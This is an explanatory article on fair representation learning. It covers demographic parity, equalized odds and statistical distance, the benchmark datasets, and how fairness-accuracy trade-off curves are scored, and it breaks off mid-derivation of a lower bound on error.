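# The trade-off between fairness and accuracy in learned representations: how it is measured and what the evidence shows

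## What a fair representation is and how its unfairness is defined

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to prevent discrimination by changing data about people before anyone trains a predictor on it. A *representation* is the transformed version of a data record, usually a short list of numbers. The harder it is to work out from the representation which group a person belongs to (sex, race, age band), the fairer it is. To be useful, it must still support predictions about something else, such as income or illness. Removing group information often makes those predictions less accurate, so papers in the field report how much accuracy a method loses as it removes more. This loss varies a lot between datasets and also depends on how unfairness is defined. The main definitions are the demographic parity gap, the equalized odds gap and the statistical distance.

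### The data owner and the people who use the data

Suppose a statistics office holds survey records with each person's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, marital status and sex. Several firms want the records to train classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The office does not want those predictions to depend on sex, which makes sex the *sensitive attribute*. It passes every record through a function, the *encoder*, and gives the firms only the output. Each firm trains its own predictor, a *downstream classifier*, on the encoded records. When a firm wants to classify a new person, the office encodes that person's record too, and the classifier receives only the encoded version.

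Papers use different names for these parties. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, call them the data owner and the prediction vendor. They say an owner should worry about indifferent vendors, who want accurate predictions and do not care whether they are fair, and adversarial vendors, who try to discriminate. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, call the parties a data producer and data consumers. The scheme in *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) also has a regulator, to whom the producer reports guarantees about fairness.

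A firm can make its classifier fair more directly, by adding a penalty for unfairness to its training objective or by adjusting the finished classifier's decisions. But both methods need the firm's cooperation, which the office cannot count on. A fair representation should work even if the firm is careless or hostile, and one encoder can serve any number of firms. The office does not need to know what they will predict, since in *Provably Fair Representations* the producer can learn the encoder without labels for the user's task. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) argues that the producer, not the consumer, should be responsible for fairness. The case for fair representations is much weaker when one organisation holds the data, trains the only classifier and wants it to be fair.

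*Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equal rates of positive predictions across groups for every possible distribution of people. An encoder that makes men and women look alike in one year's survey may fail to do so among next year's loan applicants. A claim that a representation is fair therefore applies only to a particular population.

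Deleting the sex column would be simpler than learning a fair representation, but sex can still be predicted from other columns. In the census data that most of these papers use, the "relationship" column contains the values "husband" and "wife". *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) leaves marital status out of the same data in its experiments because it predicts sex too easily. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of zip codes, which can act as a proxy for race. Education and working hours also differ between the sexes, and Le Quy and colleagues warn that deleting every correlated column might drastically reduce the data's value for prediction. Representation learning tries to alter such columns just enough to remove the information about sex while keeping them useful for prediction.

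The current idea of a fair representation comes from *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). In an earlier framework by Cynthia Dwork and others, an impartial party maps people to new representations, and vendors build classifiers on them. But that framework assumed that a measure of how similar two people are was already available, and it had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues used an algorithm to learn the mapping. Their method places a set of "prototypes" among the data points and replaces each record with a list of probabilities, one per prototype, which are higher for nearer prototypes. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the original record, and the error in predicting the label. They tested the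 method on German credit records, census incomes and hospital stays. By 2021 it had become a standard baseline, according to *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021).

### Three measures of unfairness

In an invented example, an encoder takes the records of 100 men and 100 women and turns each record into one of four codes. The label is whether the person is a high earner.

| Code | Men | High earners among them | Women | High earners among them |
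|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| 4 | 40 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |

$A$ denotes the group (0 for men, 1 for women), $Y$ the true label, $Z$ the representation and $g$ a downstream classifier that outputs 0 or 1. A firm that wants accuracy will predict "high earner" for codes 3 and 4, where high earners are the majority, and will be correct for 153 of the 200 people.

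The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions:

$$\Delta_{DP}(g) = \big|P(g(Z)=1 \mid A=0) - P(g(Z)=1 \mid A=1)\big|$$

Here 60% of men and 45% of women get a positive answer, so the gap is 0.15.

The *equalized odds gap* makes the comparison among people with the same true label, and adds up the results:

$$\Delta_{EO}(g) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \big|P(g(Z)=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(g(Z)=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\big|$$

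Among high earners, the classifier correctly identifies 44 of 50 men (88%) and 30 of 40 women (75%), a difference of 0.13. Among the rest, it wrongly labels 16 of 50 men (32%) and 15 of 60 women (25%) as high earners, a difference of 0.07. Madras and colleagues add the two differences, which gives a gap of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2. Jovanović and colleagues average them, so the same classifier would score 0.10. A reader who compares numbers across papers has to check which version each one uses.

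A classifier can do well on one gap and badly on the other. The *base rate*, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is 50% for the men and 40% for the women. A classifier that made no mistakes would therefore have an equalized odds gap of zero but a demographic parity gap of 0.10, which is the usual argument for equalized odds. Zemel and colleagues also point out that an employer could satisfy demographic parity by interviewing equal shares of two groups while deliberately picking unqualified members of one, expecting them to fail. However, equalized odds is measured against the recorded labels as if they were true, and historical labels may reflect past discrimination. Papers on representations mostly report the demographic parity gap, partly to allow comparison with earlier papers that report only that gap.

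Both gaps belong to one classifier. The office needs a number that belongs to the representation, because it does not know which classifiers the firms will train. The *statistical distance*, also known as total variation distance, is such a number. It is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test $\mu$ on the representation can produce between the groups:

$$\Delta^* = \max_{\mu} \big|P(\mu(Z)=1 \mid A=0) - P(\mu(Z)=1 \mid A=1)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z} |p_0(z) - p_1(z)|$$

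Here $p_0(z)$ and $p_1(z)$ are the shares of men and women with code $z$ (for continuous representations, an integral replaces the sum). The distance is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they never share a code. In the example, the share of men is higher than the share of women by 5 percentage points at code 2 and by 20 at code 4, and lower at the other two codes. The test that produces the largest difference is positive for codes 2 and 4, which cover 70% of men and 45% of women, so the distance is 0.25. Some papers leave out the factor of one half and get a number twice as large.

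*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) defines a representation as fair at level $\gamma$ if this distance is at most $\gamma$. This is stricter than the 2013 method, which compared only averages. Suppose there are two prototypes, and every man has the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of the women have (1, 0) and the other half have (0, 1). The averages agree, so a linear score has the same mean in both groups. But anyone can tell the sexes apart perfectly by checking whether either probability equals 1, so the statistical distance is 1. Zemel and colleagues report that, on census data, the sexes' average probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. This is therefore good evidence about linear predictors but weak evidence about others.

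### One bound for every downstream classifier

The statistical distance limits the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier, and the proof is nearly immediate. A downstream classifier is a function that takes in the representation and answers 0 or 1. So it is one of the tests over which the distance takes its maximum, and its gap cannot exceed that maximum:

$$\Delta_{DP}(g) \le \Delta^* \quad \text{for every } g$$

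In the example, no firm can produce a gap above 0.25, however it trained the classifier and whatever the task. The accurate classifier has a gap of 0.15. A firm that set out to favour men could reach 0.25 by approving codes 2 and 4, although that rule makes little sense as a way to predict income.

The same number says how well anyone can recover the sensitive attribute. Let an *adversary* $h$ be a model that guesses the group from the representation. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two groups:

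$$BA(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(h(Z)=0 \mid A=0) + P(h(Z)=1 \mid A=1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + P(h(Z)=1 \mid A=1) - P(h(Z)=1 \mid A=0)\big]$$

The difference in the last bracket is again the difference that a test produces between the groups, and its largest possible value is $\Delta^*$. The best adversary therefore has a balanced accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + \Delta^*}{2}$$

The best adversary guesses, for each code, the group in which that code is more common. In the example, it guesses "man" for codes 2 and 4 and "woman" for codes 1 and 3. These guesses are right for 70% of men and 55% of women, an average of 62.5%, which equals (1 + 0.25)/2, where 0.25 is the distance. When the distance is zero, the best adversary's average accuracy is 50%.

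Balanced accuracy matters here because groups often differ in size. About 67% of the people in the Adult census data are men, so a model that always guesses "man" has an ordinary accuracy of about 67% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

Madras and colleagues prove the bound, and connect the two results, by reading any unfair classifier's positive answers as guesses of "man". The accurate classifier above then guesses sex correctly for 60% of men and 55% of women, a balanced accuracy of 57.5%, which is (1 + 0.15)/2. Every unfair classifier is in this sense an adversary, and the best adversary is at least as accurate. This is why many methods train an encoder against an adversary. But the bound requires the best adversary. A weaker one gives a number that is too low, so the owner underestimates what a hostile user could do.

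The statistical distance between the groups as a whole does not bound the equalized odds gap. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) write in *Fair Normalizing Flows* that the statistical distance bounds equalized odds as well, and *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* contains a similar remark, but this is false if taken literally to mean the overall distance. Suppose half of each sex are high earners, and an encoder gives code H to high-earning men and low-earning women, and code L to everyone else. Half of each group has code H, so the distance is zero. A classifier that predicts "high earner" for H and "low earner" for L is right about every man and wrong about every woman, so its equalized odds gap is 2, the worst possible. Madras and colleagues state an inequality that bounds the gap by the sum of two distances between the groups, one among people with a positive label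 and one among people with a negative label. In the four-code example these distances are 0.24 and 0.28, so no downstream classifier can have an equalized odds gap above 0.52, roughly twice the overall distance of 0.25.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on how much fairness reduces accuracy comes from a few public tabular datasets. The table below lists the first five in the versions used by Balunović and colleagues. For ACSIncome, it uses the version from Ding and colleagues, with sex as the sensitive attribute, as in Jovanović and colleagues.

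| Dataset | One row is | Label | Sensitive attribute | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | a person in a 1994 US census survey | income above $50,000 a year | sex | 48,842 (45,222 without missing values) |
| Communities and Crime | a US community | violent crime rate above or below the median | racial make-up of the community | 1,994 |
| COMPAS | a defendant in Broward County, Florida | new offence within two years | race (African-American or Caucasian) | 5,278 |
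| Law School | an application to a US law school, mostly 2005–2006 | admission | race (white or non-white) | 86,022 |
| Heritage Health | a medical record (patients can have several) | Charlson index, a score of illness that predicts ten-year survival, in two classes | age (above or below 60) | 218,415 |
| ACSIncome | a working person over 16 in the American Community Survey | income above $50,000 a year | sex | 1,664,500 (whole US, 2018) |

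Each row in Communities and Crime describes a community, whereas rows in the other datasets describe people. Balunović and colleagues assign each community to one of two groups by comparing a fifth of its white percentage with its Black, Asian and Hispanic percentages. A demographic parity gap on this dataset is therefore a difference between two kinds of communities. The white percentage is also one of the six input columns they keep, so the group is nearly explicit in the raw data.

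Papers sometimes use the same dataset name for different data. COMPAS, named after risk-scoring software used in US courts, has 7,214 rows in its raw form, 6,172 after the cleaning that Le Quy and colleagues apply, and 5,278 when researchers then keep only two racial groups. "Law School" can also mean a different dataset, a 1991 survey of 20,798 students at 163 schools in which the label is passing the bar exam. Both Le Quy and colleagues and *Reranking individuals* (2024) use that one. For Heritage Health, Zemel and colleagues predicted whether a patient would spend any days in hospital and split the patients at age 65, while later papers predict the Charlson index and split at 60, so two accuracy figures "on Health" may not be comparable.

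Adult is the field's default dataset. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it, and they built ACSIncome as a replacement, partly because they consider Adult's income threshold unrepresentative. The older datasets are still in use, and the experiments in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) use all of the first five.

### Why accuracy may fall

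Education, occupation and working hours help to predict income, but they also differ between men and women. An encoder that makes the sexes hard to tell apart has to remove some of the information in these variables, including some that is useful for predicting income. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) mentions the extreme case of an encoder that assigns codes at random. Such codes are perfectly fair but useless for predicting income.

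When the base rates differ, better engineering cannot remove all of the loss in accuracy. In the four-code example, 50% of the men and 40% of the women are high earners, so a classifier that is right about everybody must give positive answers to the two groups at different rates. A representation with distance zero forces the rates to be equal, so the classifier must get at least one person wrong. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) derives a lower bound on error from this observation.

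When the groups have equal base rates, a representation can be fair without losing accuracy, as an example from Balunović and colleagues shows. Each record is a pair of numbers. One group clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label is positive when the two numbers have the same sign. The second number reveals the group. Deleting it would hide the group but ruin the prediction, because a positive first number goes with a positive label in one group and a negative label in the other. An encoder can instead flip both signs for everyone in the second group, which requires it to use the sensitive attribute it is hiding. The two groups then overlap exactly, and the sign of the first number predicts the label almost perfectly.

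## How trade-off curves are drawn, compared and scored

Most methods can trade accuracy for fairness or the reverse, so one accuracy figure and one fairness gap are little help in judging a method. Researchers therefore train the same method many times with different *fairness weights* (the training setting that controls how much unfairness counts relative to prediction error) and plot the results as a *trade-off curve*. They then compare the curves of different methods, which is hard because the curves often cross and the usual ways of scoring a whole curve can rank the same methods differently.

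### The protocol

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, describe their procedure in detail, and other papers do something similar:

1. Choose a list of fairness weights. For LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, they used ten values between 0.1 and 4.
2. Train one encoder per weight on the training set.
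3. Freeze each encoder and pass the training and test records through it.
4. Train a downstream classifier on the encoded training records. Theirs was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy and demographic parity gap on the encoded test records.
6. Repeat with other random seeds.
7. Discard every model that some other model beats, and plot the rest.

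In step 4 the researcher acts as the firm that receives the data. The encoder must stay frozen because the firm cannot change it. If the encoder kept learning alongside the classifier, the experiment would measure what a cooperative firm could achieve, which is an easier problem.

Papers differ in how they summarize repeated runs and in which measure of unfairness they plot. Gupta and colleagues run the downstream classifier five times on each representation and record the average accuracy and the largest gap, to show typical performance and worst-case bias. Balunović and colleagues average over five seeds, and their main plots show the statistical distance instead of a classifier's gap. The same encoder can look quite different in the two papers, because the largest of five gaps is at least as big as the average gap, and the statistical distance is at least as big as any classifier's gap.

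The spacing of the weights also affects the curve. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, warn that evenly spaced weights tend to produce clusters of nearly identical models with gaps between them, so they space the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale instead.

### Dominated models

The first four rows below give hypothetical figures for models produced by the protocol. The last row is a *constant classifier*, which gives everyone the same answer. Its accuracy is the actual figure for the Adult test set, where 24.6% of people earn more than $50,000, so answering "no" for everybody is right 75.4% of the time.

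| Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.18 | yes |
| 84% | 0.10 | yes |
| 83% | 0.12 | no |
| 82% | 0.04 | yes |
| 75.4% (constant) | 0 | yes |

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. The 84% model dominates the 83% model because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Nobody who cares only about these two measures would choose the 83% model. Every other pair involves a trade-off. For example, going from the 84% model to the 82% model lowers accuracy by two points and reduces the gap from 0.10 to 0.04. The four models that no other model dominates form the *Pareto frontier* of the models tried.

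If a regulator allowed a gap of at most 0.05, the best of these models would be the one with 82% accuracy. An organisation could do slightly better by applying the 84% model to a random sixth of people and the 82% model to the rest, which gives an expected accuracy of 82.3% and a gap of at most 0.05. Mixing models this way may not be acceptable, since two identical people could get different answers. A curve drawn with straight lines between the points assumes that mixing is allowed, while a staircase assumes that only the trained models are available.

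### Scoring a whole curve

*Hypervolume* is the most common score. It is the area of the region that the frontier dominates, out to some reference point that stands for a bad result. With two measures, let $a(t)$ be the best accuracy among models with a gap of at most $t$, and let the reference point have accuracy $a_0$ and gap $d_0$. Then

$$HV = \int_0^{d_0} \max\big(0,\; a(t) - a_0\big)\, dt$$

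Take the constant classifier's accuracy, 75.4%, as $a_0$ and a gap of 0.20 as $d_0$. The area is then a row of rectangles:

| Allowed gap | Best model | Points above 75.4% | Width | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | constant | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.04 to 0.10 | 82% | 6.6 | 0.06 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 to 0.18 | 84% | 8.6 | 0.08 | 0.688 |
| 0.18 to 0.20 | 85% | 9.6 | 0.02 | 0.192 |

The hypervolume is 1.276. An ideal point, with 85% accuracy and no gap, would give an area of 9.6 × 0.20 = 1.92, so the relative hypervolume is 0.66. Joining the points with straight lines would raise the area to 1.508, about 18% more, although the models are the same.

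*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives three reasons for using hypervolume: a larger hypervolume means that the frontier covers a wider range of trade-offs, it often means that the frontier is closer to the true optimum, and ranking by hypervolume always agrees with dominance. The third reason is the strongest. If one method's frontier dominates another's, it has the larger hypervolume for any reference point that is worse than every model on both measures. When the frontiers cross, which one has the larger hypervolume can depend on the reference point.

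Gupta and colleagues use the *area over the parity-accuracy curve*, a measure related to hypervolume. They put the gap on the vertical axis, so the good region lies above the curve. They first discard every model whose gap is larger than that in the true labels, reasoning that a fair representation should at least improve on the data. They keep the undominated models, draw bars as in the table above, and subtract the accuracy of a random or majority guess. Finally, they divide by the largest area possible on that dataset, so the maximum is 1.

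That largest area comes from a thought experiment. Imagine a classifier that knows everyone's true label. Its accuracy is 100% and its gap equals the gap in the labels. To get the gap down to some smaller value $\Delta$, it has to answer wrongly for some people, and a linear program finds the smallest number of wrong answers that will do. With two groups the solution is simple: change answers in the smaller group, where each change moves the group's rate the most. If the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of the population and the labels have a gap of $\Delta_{\text{data}}$, then

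$$\text{smallest error} = p\,(\Delta_{\text{data}} - \Delta)$$

Suppose a third of the people in the example are women and the gap in the labels is 0.20. The ideal classifier then has 93.3% accuracy at a gap of zero, rising to 100% at a gap of 0.20. The area between this line and the constant classifier is 4.253, so the example's score is 1.276/4.253 = 0.30.

Most of the shortfall in a score of 0.30 has nothing to do with fairness. Nobody can predict income perfectly from census records, so even a method that kept the full 85% accuracy with no gap would score only 0.45. Gupta and colleagues considered replacing the 100% ceiling with the accuracy of a real model, but the score would then depend on which model they chose. Their method had the highest score on Adult, 0.307. Such scores are useful for ranking methods on one dataset, but much less useful for judging how much accuracy is lost by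 making predictions fairer.

The area also depends on the downstream classifier. Gupta and colleagues compare LAFTR with MIFR, a method that combines an adversary with a bound on how much information the representation contains. On Adult, LAFTR scores higher when the classifier is logistic regression (0.235 against 0.221), but MIFR scores much higher when it is a random forest (0.231 against 0.089), even though the encoders are the same.

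Simpler scores use one model from each curve. *Accuracy at a fixed gap* is the easiest to explain to someone who has to meet a legal limit. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), a study of ways to remove bias from text classifiers, discusses another score, the distance from a model to the ideal point. If the ideal is 100% accuracy and no gap, the 82% model in the example is closest, at a distance of 0.184, followed by the 84% model at 0.189. This distance treats one percentage point of accuracy as equal to 0.01 of gap, a value judgement that few users will have made consciously.

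### When the scores disagree

Suppose method P has the frontier above, and method Q has produced two models, one with 84.5% accuracy and a gap of 0.08 and one with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.03. The constant classifier is available to both methods. The curves cross, so Q is better for someone who can accept a gap of 0.08, and P is better for someone whose limit is 0.05.

Hypervolume has to settle this somehow, and the reference point decides how. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) places it 0.05 beyond the worst value that any method produced, while *FairRF* (2026), which searches for fair settings of a random forest, adds 0.5. The largest gap here is 0.18, so the two rules put the limit at 0.23 and 0.68. (Keeping the reference accuracy at 75.4% is harmless, because lowering it would add the same area to both methods.)

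| Score | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at a gap of at most 0.05 | **82%** | 80% |
| Hypervolume, gap limit 0.23 | 1.564 | **1.595** |
| Hypervolume, gap limit 0.68 | **5.884** | 5.690 |

P wins in the last row only because its least fair model is half a point more accurate than Q's best, and the distant limit counts that half point across a wide range of gaps that nobody would want. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) warn about this effect. Their paper, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, describes how to build fair classifiers from the outputs of large language models. Their basic score is also an area above the constant classifier's accuracy. They found that a method could score well through accuracy alone, even with poor results at small gaps, so they changed the score to emphasize small gaps more.

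Other papers choose the reference point with a preference in mind. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) argues that the fairness loss is harder to reduce than the classification loss, and so uses a reference point that favours fairness. Its own method then scores best. The choice may be reasonable, but the ranking could depend on it. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tested 30 reference settings in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* and found that the order of methods stayed largely the same, so reversals like the one above are possible but far from inevitable.

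Sakata and Fukuchi found that ordinary hypervolume and an "inverted" version can rank methods differently. The inverted version measures the area from the best corner out to a method's points, so a method with some very bad models gets a high (poor) score. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, a method called FairBiNN beat their own on ordinary hypervolume, 0.888 to 0.858, but was much worse on the inverted score, 0.258 to 0.101. The same reversal occurred on COMPAS. FairBiNN reached some excellent trade-offs but produced poor models at some settings. Ordinary hypervolume is therefore more useful to someone who can train many models and keep the best, while the inverted score matters more to someone who has to pick a setting in advance.

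Picking one model per method makes comparisons even less reliable. Han and colleagues compared four debiasing methods on short biographies, where the task is to predict a person's profession. They chose one model per method by seven different rules, such as "most accurate", "fairest" and "fairest among those that lose at most 5 points of accuracy", and measured each chosen model's distance from the ideal point. Each method came first under at least one rule, so a researcher who picked the rule afterwards could have declared any of them the winner. Han and colleagues recommend an area score because it needs no such choice. They also offer a partial version, restricted to the accuracies or gaps that a user would accept. The user has to state that range first, which seems to me the right order.

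 *First-See-Then-Design* comes at the problem from another side.

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) pairs hypervolume with a "fairness gain", which sums the difference in fairness between two sets of models at each level of performance. For P and Q, this comparison would reveal a crossing that a single area hides, with P fairer at 82% accuracy (a gap of 0.04 against 0.08) and Q fairer at 84% (0.08 against 0.10).

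### How the fairness weight enters training

Most methods that act during training minimise a weighted sum:

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fairness weight. Adding two objectives to get one number is called *linear scalarisation* in optimisation theory. Wei and Niethammer point out that it can miss parts of the frontier, no matter how many weights a researcher tries.

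The five models show why. Suppose that the 84% model did not exist. Nothing would then dominate the 83% model, and it would belong on the frontier. Write errors in percentage points and gaps in hundredths. The weighted sums are

- 15 + 18λ for the 85% model,
- 17 + 12λ for the 83% model,
- 18 + 4λ for the 82% model.

The 83% model beats the 85% model only if λ is above 1/3, and it beats the 82% model only if λ is below 1/8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so no weight selects the 83% model. Choosing a model by weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line across the plot until it touches the last available point, which is never a point in a dent of the frontier.

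*Chebyshev scalarisation* replaces the sum with a maximum. It measures how far each objective is from its own best value $z_i^*$, multiplies by a weight, and minimises the larger result:

$$\max_i \; \lambda_i \,\big|J_i - z_i^*\big|$$

In the example, the best error is 15 and the best gap is 0. With a weight of 5 on error and 1 on the gap, the 85% model scores 18, the 83% model 12, the 82% model 15 and the constant classifier 48, so the 83% model wins. With suitable weights, this method can find any point on the frontier without extra computation. But some solutions are only *weakly* optimal, meaning that no other model is better on both measures, but one may be better on one and equal on the other. Wei and Niethammer also rescale the two losses to a common range first, since otherwise the weights mean little.

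The theoretical advantage may not matter much in practice. An organisation that can mix models at random could use the 85% model for four people in seven and the 82% model for the rest, giving 83.7% accuracy at a gap of at most 0.12. That is better than the 83% model that the weighted sum missed. Dents in the frontier therefore matter mainly to organisations that rule out mixing.

Balunović and colleagues tried both schemes on Communities and Crime with their flow-based encoder. The area under the curve was 0.6036 with the weighted sum and 0.6051 with the Chebyshev version. Although the Chebyshev area is larger, they conclude from their plot that the weighted sum does slightly better, and suggest that the frontier has almost no dents and that random variation in training explains the rest. The difference of 0.0015 is too small to favor either scheme, since the test set has only 399 communities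 and classifying one more of them correctly raises accuracy by 0.0025.

### The constant classifier

A constant classifier needs no data or encoder, and its demographic parity gap is always zero, so a fair method is useful only to the extent that it is more accurate. The table below compares the constant classifier's accuracy with that of an ordinary neural network on the original features, using test-set label shares and network accuracies from Balunović and colleagues.

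| Dataset | Constant classifier | Neural network | Accuracy in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.4% | 85.0% | 9.6 points |
| COMPAS | 55.6% | 65.3% | 9.7 points |
| Heritage Health | 68.0% | 80.1% | 12.1 points |
| Law School | 73.7% | 88.2% | 14.5 points |
| Communities and Crime | 50.4% | 85.5% | 35.1 points |

An encoder that destroyed all the information in its input would lower a downstream classifier's accuracy by about ten points on Adult and by 35 on Crime. A three-point loss is therefore nearly a third of what the features contribute to accuracy on Adult, but less than a tenth on Crime. Fairness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on Adult partly because the features add so little to begin with.

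A hypervolume can make every method look good if its reference accuracy is set below that of the constant classifier. If the reference accuracy in the example were 0% instead of 75.4%, the relative hypervolume would rise from 0.66 to 0.96, and the constant classifier alone would score 0.89.

The constant classifier, which has a gap of zero, is a weak baseline for models with larger gaps. Xian and colleagues use a stricter one: the straight line from the ordinary, unconstrained classifier to the constant one. Anyone can reach this line by giving a random share of people the constant answer and using the ordinary classifier for the rest. In the example, the line is at 80.7% accuracy for a gap of 0.10 and 77.5% for a gap of 0.04. The models with 84% and 82% accuracy beat it by 3.3 and 4.5 percentage points, which is the fairness method's contribution.

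*Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes a similar benchmarking tool, Fairea, which randomly alters more and more of the original model's predictions and plots the resulting accuracy and fairness as a baseline. A method that gains fairness but loses some accuracy counts as a "good" trade-off if it does better than this baseline and a "bad" one if it does worse.

Balanced accuracy, computed on the label instead of the sensitive attribute, is another way to deal with the problem, because a constant classifier scores 50% on every dataset. This hardly changes the scale on Crime, where the labels split almost evenly, but it changes it a lot on Adult, where the labels are skewed. Readers therefore need to know which kind of accuracy a paper reports, and this is not always clear. Balunović and colleagues write in a caption that they report balanced accuracy because the data are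 skewed, but their network's 85.0% on Adult looks like a typical plain accuracy for that dataset.

### Noise, selection and tuning

Test sets are finite, so every point on a curve has a margin of error. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ records, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. The Adult test set has 15,060 records, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.6 points around an accuracy of 85%. On the 399 communities in the Crime test set, the margin around 80% is about 4 points. The gap has a larger margin because each group is smaller than the whole test set. If about half of each group gets a positive prediction, the margin for the gap on Crime is roughly 0.10. Many differences in the gap between methods on that dataset are smaller than this.

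Results also vary between training runs, and the usual five seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. In Sakata and Fukuchi's experiments on COMPAS, FairBiNN had a hypervolume of 0.841 and their own method had 0.816, but the standard deviations were 0.074 and 0.038, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues repeat only the training of the downstream classifier, which leaves out any variation from retraining the encoder.

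When researchers use the test set to decide which models to keep, noise in the scores makes the kept models look better than they are. Imagine 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 82% and the same true gap. On a test set of 399 records, the luckiest would appear about 3.6 points more accurate than it is, if the models' errors were independent. The real effect is smaller because models tested on the same records share some of their errors. Discarding dominated models keeps the lucky ones. Wei and Niethammer discard models by test score, and so does *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*. Xian and colleagues and Han and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing models on separate validation data and using the test set only for the final scores.

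Unequal tuning has a similar effect. Adding a model to a frontier can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, so a method with more attempts has an advantage. Gupta and colleagues trained 90 models for one competitor, Adversarial Forgetting, and ten for LAFTR, because the methods have different numbers of settings. Adversarial Forgetting still had the lowest score on Adult. Gupta and colleagues also tried five values of an extra setting for their own method before choosing one. But they gave every method a representation of eight numbers and networks of similar size, which removes a common source of unfair comparisons. Sakata and Fukuchi used ten trade-off settings for every method.

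### The measured frontier and the best possible one

All these frontiers consist of models that somebody happened to train. The *best possible* frontier is a property of the population. Sakata and Fukuchi define it over all classifiers $f$, including those that no known algorithm would find. For each allowed gap $\delta$, it gives

$$\max_f \; \text{Acc}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta_{DP}(f) \le \delta$$

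Apart from noise, a measured frontier can only lie on or below the best possible curve. If a method loses five points of accuracy in reaching a small fairness gap, some of the loss may be unavoidable and some may be due to the method, and the plot alone doesn't show how much is which. Comparing several methods helps only a little, because they may all fall short in the same way. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) notes that the best possible curve can't be determined exactly from a finite sample, and instead puts confidence intervals around an estimate of it.

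The formula above limits the gap of one classifier, but a data owner who releases a representation wants to limit the gap of every classifier that a firm might train on it. If the owner knows the task, this makes no difference in principle, because the owner can release the best fair classifier's yes-or-no answer as the whole representation, and the statistical distance of that bit equals the classifier's gap. But the bit would be useless for any other task. An encoder that serves several firms must keep more information within the same limit on distance, so it may well be less accurate on each task than a classifier built for that task alone.

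## What mathematics proves about the cost in accuracy

The best possible curve depends on the population, and one limit on it follows from the base rates alone. When base rates differ between groups, a classifier with no demographic parity gap must make some mistakes, and Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon calculate the least possible error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Their result applies to every classifier, whether or not an encoder prepares its input. But it limits the total error, not the accuracy that a classifier loses by becoming fair, and that loss can be smaller or larger than the limit.

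### The floor on the two groups' errors

Let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be the two groups' base rates, $e_0$ and $e_1$ a classifier's error rates on them, and $\Delta_{BR} = |b_0 - b_1|$ the base-rate gap. Zhao and Gordon prove that a classifier with a demographic parity gap of zero satisfies

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \Delta_{BR}$$

The proof starts inside one group. Let $q_a$ be the share of group $a$ that gets a positive answer. A wrong "yes" adds one positive answer to the true number and a wrong "no" takes one away, so $q_a$ can differ from the base rate only through mistakes:

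$$|b_a - q_a| \le e_a$$

The error rate can be larger than this difference, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Under exact demographic parity both groups have the same rate $q$. The triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then gives

$$|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - q| + |q - b_1| \le e_0 + e_1$$

If two groups have different base rates, a classifier that predicts positives at the same rate for both must differ from the base rate of at least one group. The two differences add up to at least the gap between the base rates, and each percentage point of difference means the classifier is wrong about at least 1% of that group.

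At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the base-rate gap or more. The 2022 journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* compares this to an uncertainty principle.

If the classifier is only approximately fair, the groups' rates $q_0$ and $q_1$ differ, and the route from $b_0$ to $b_1$ has a third leg, whose length is the demographic parity gap. The floor falls by that amount:

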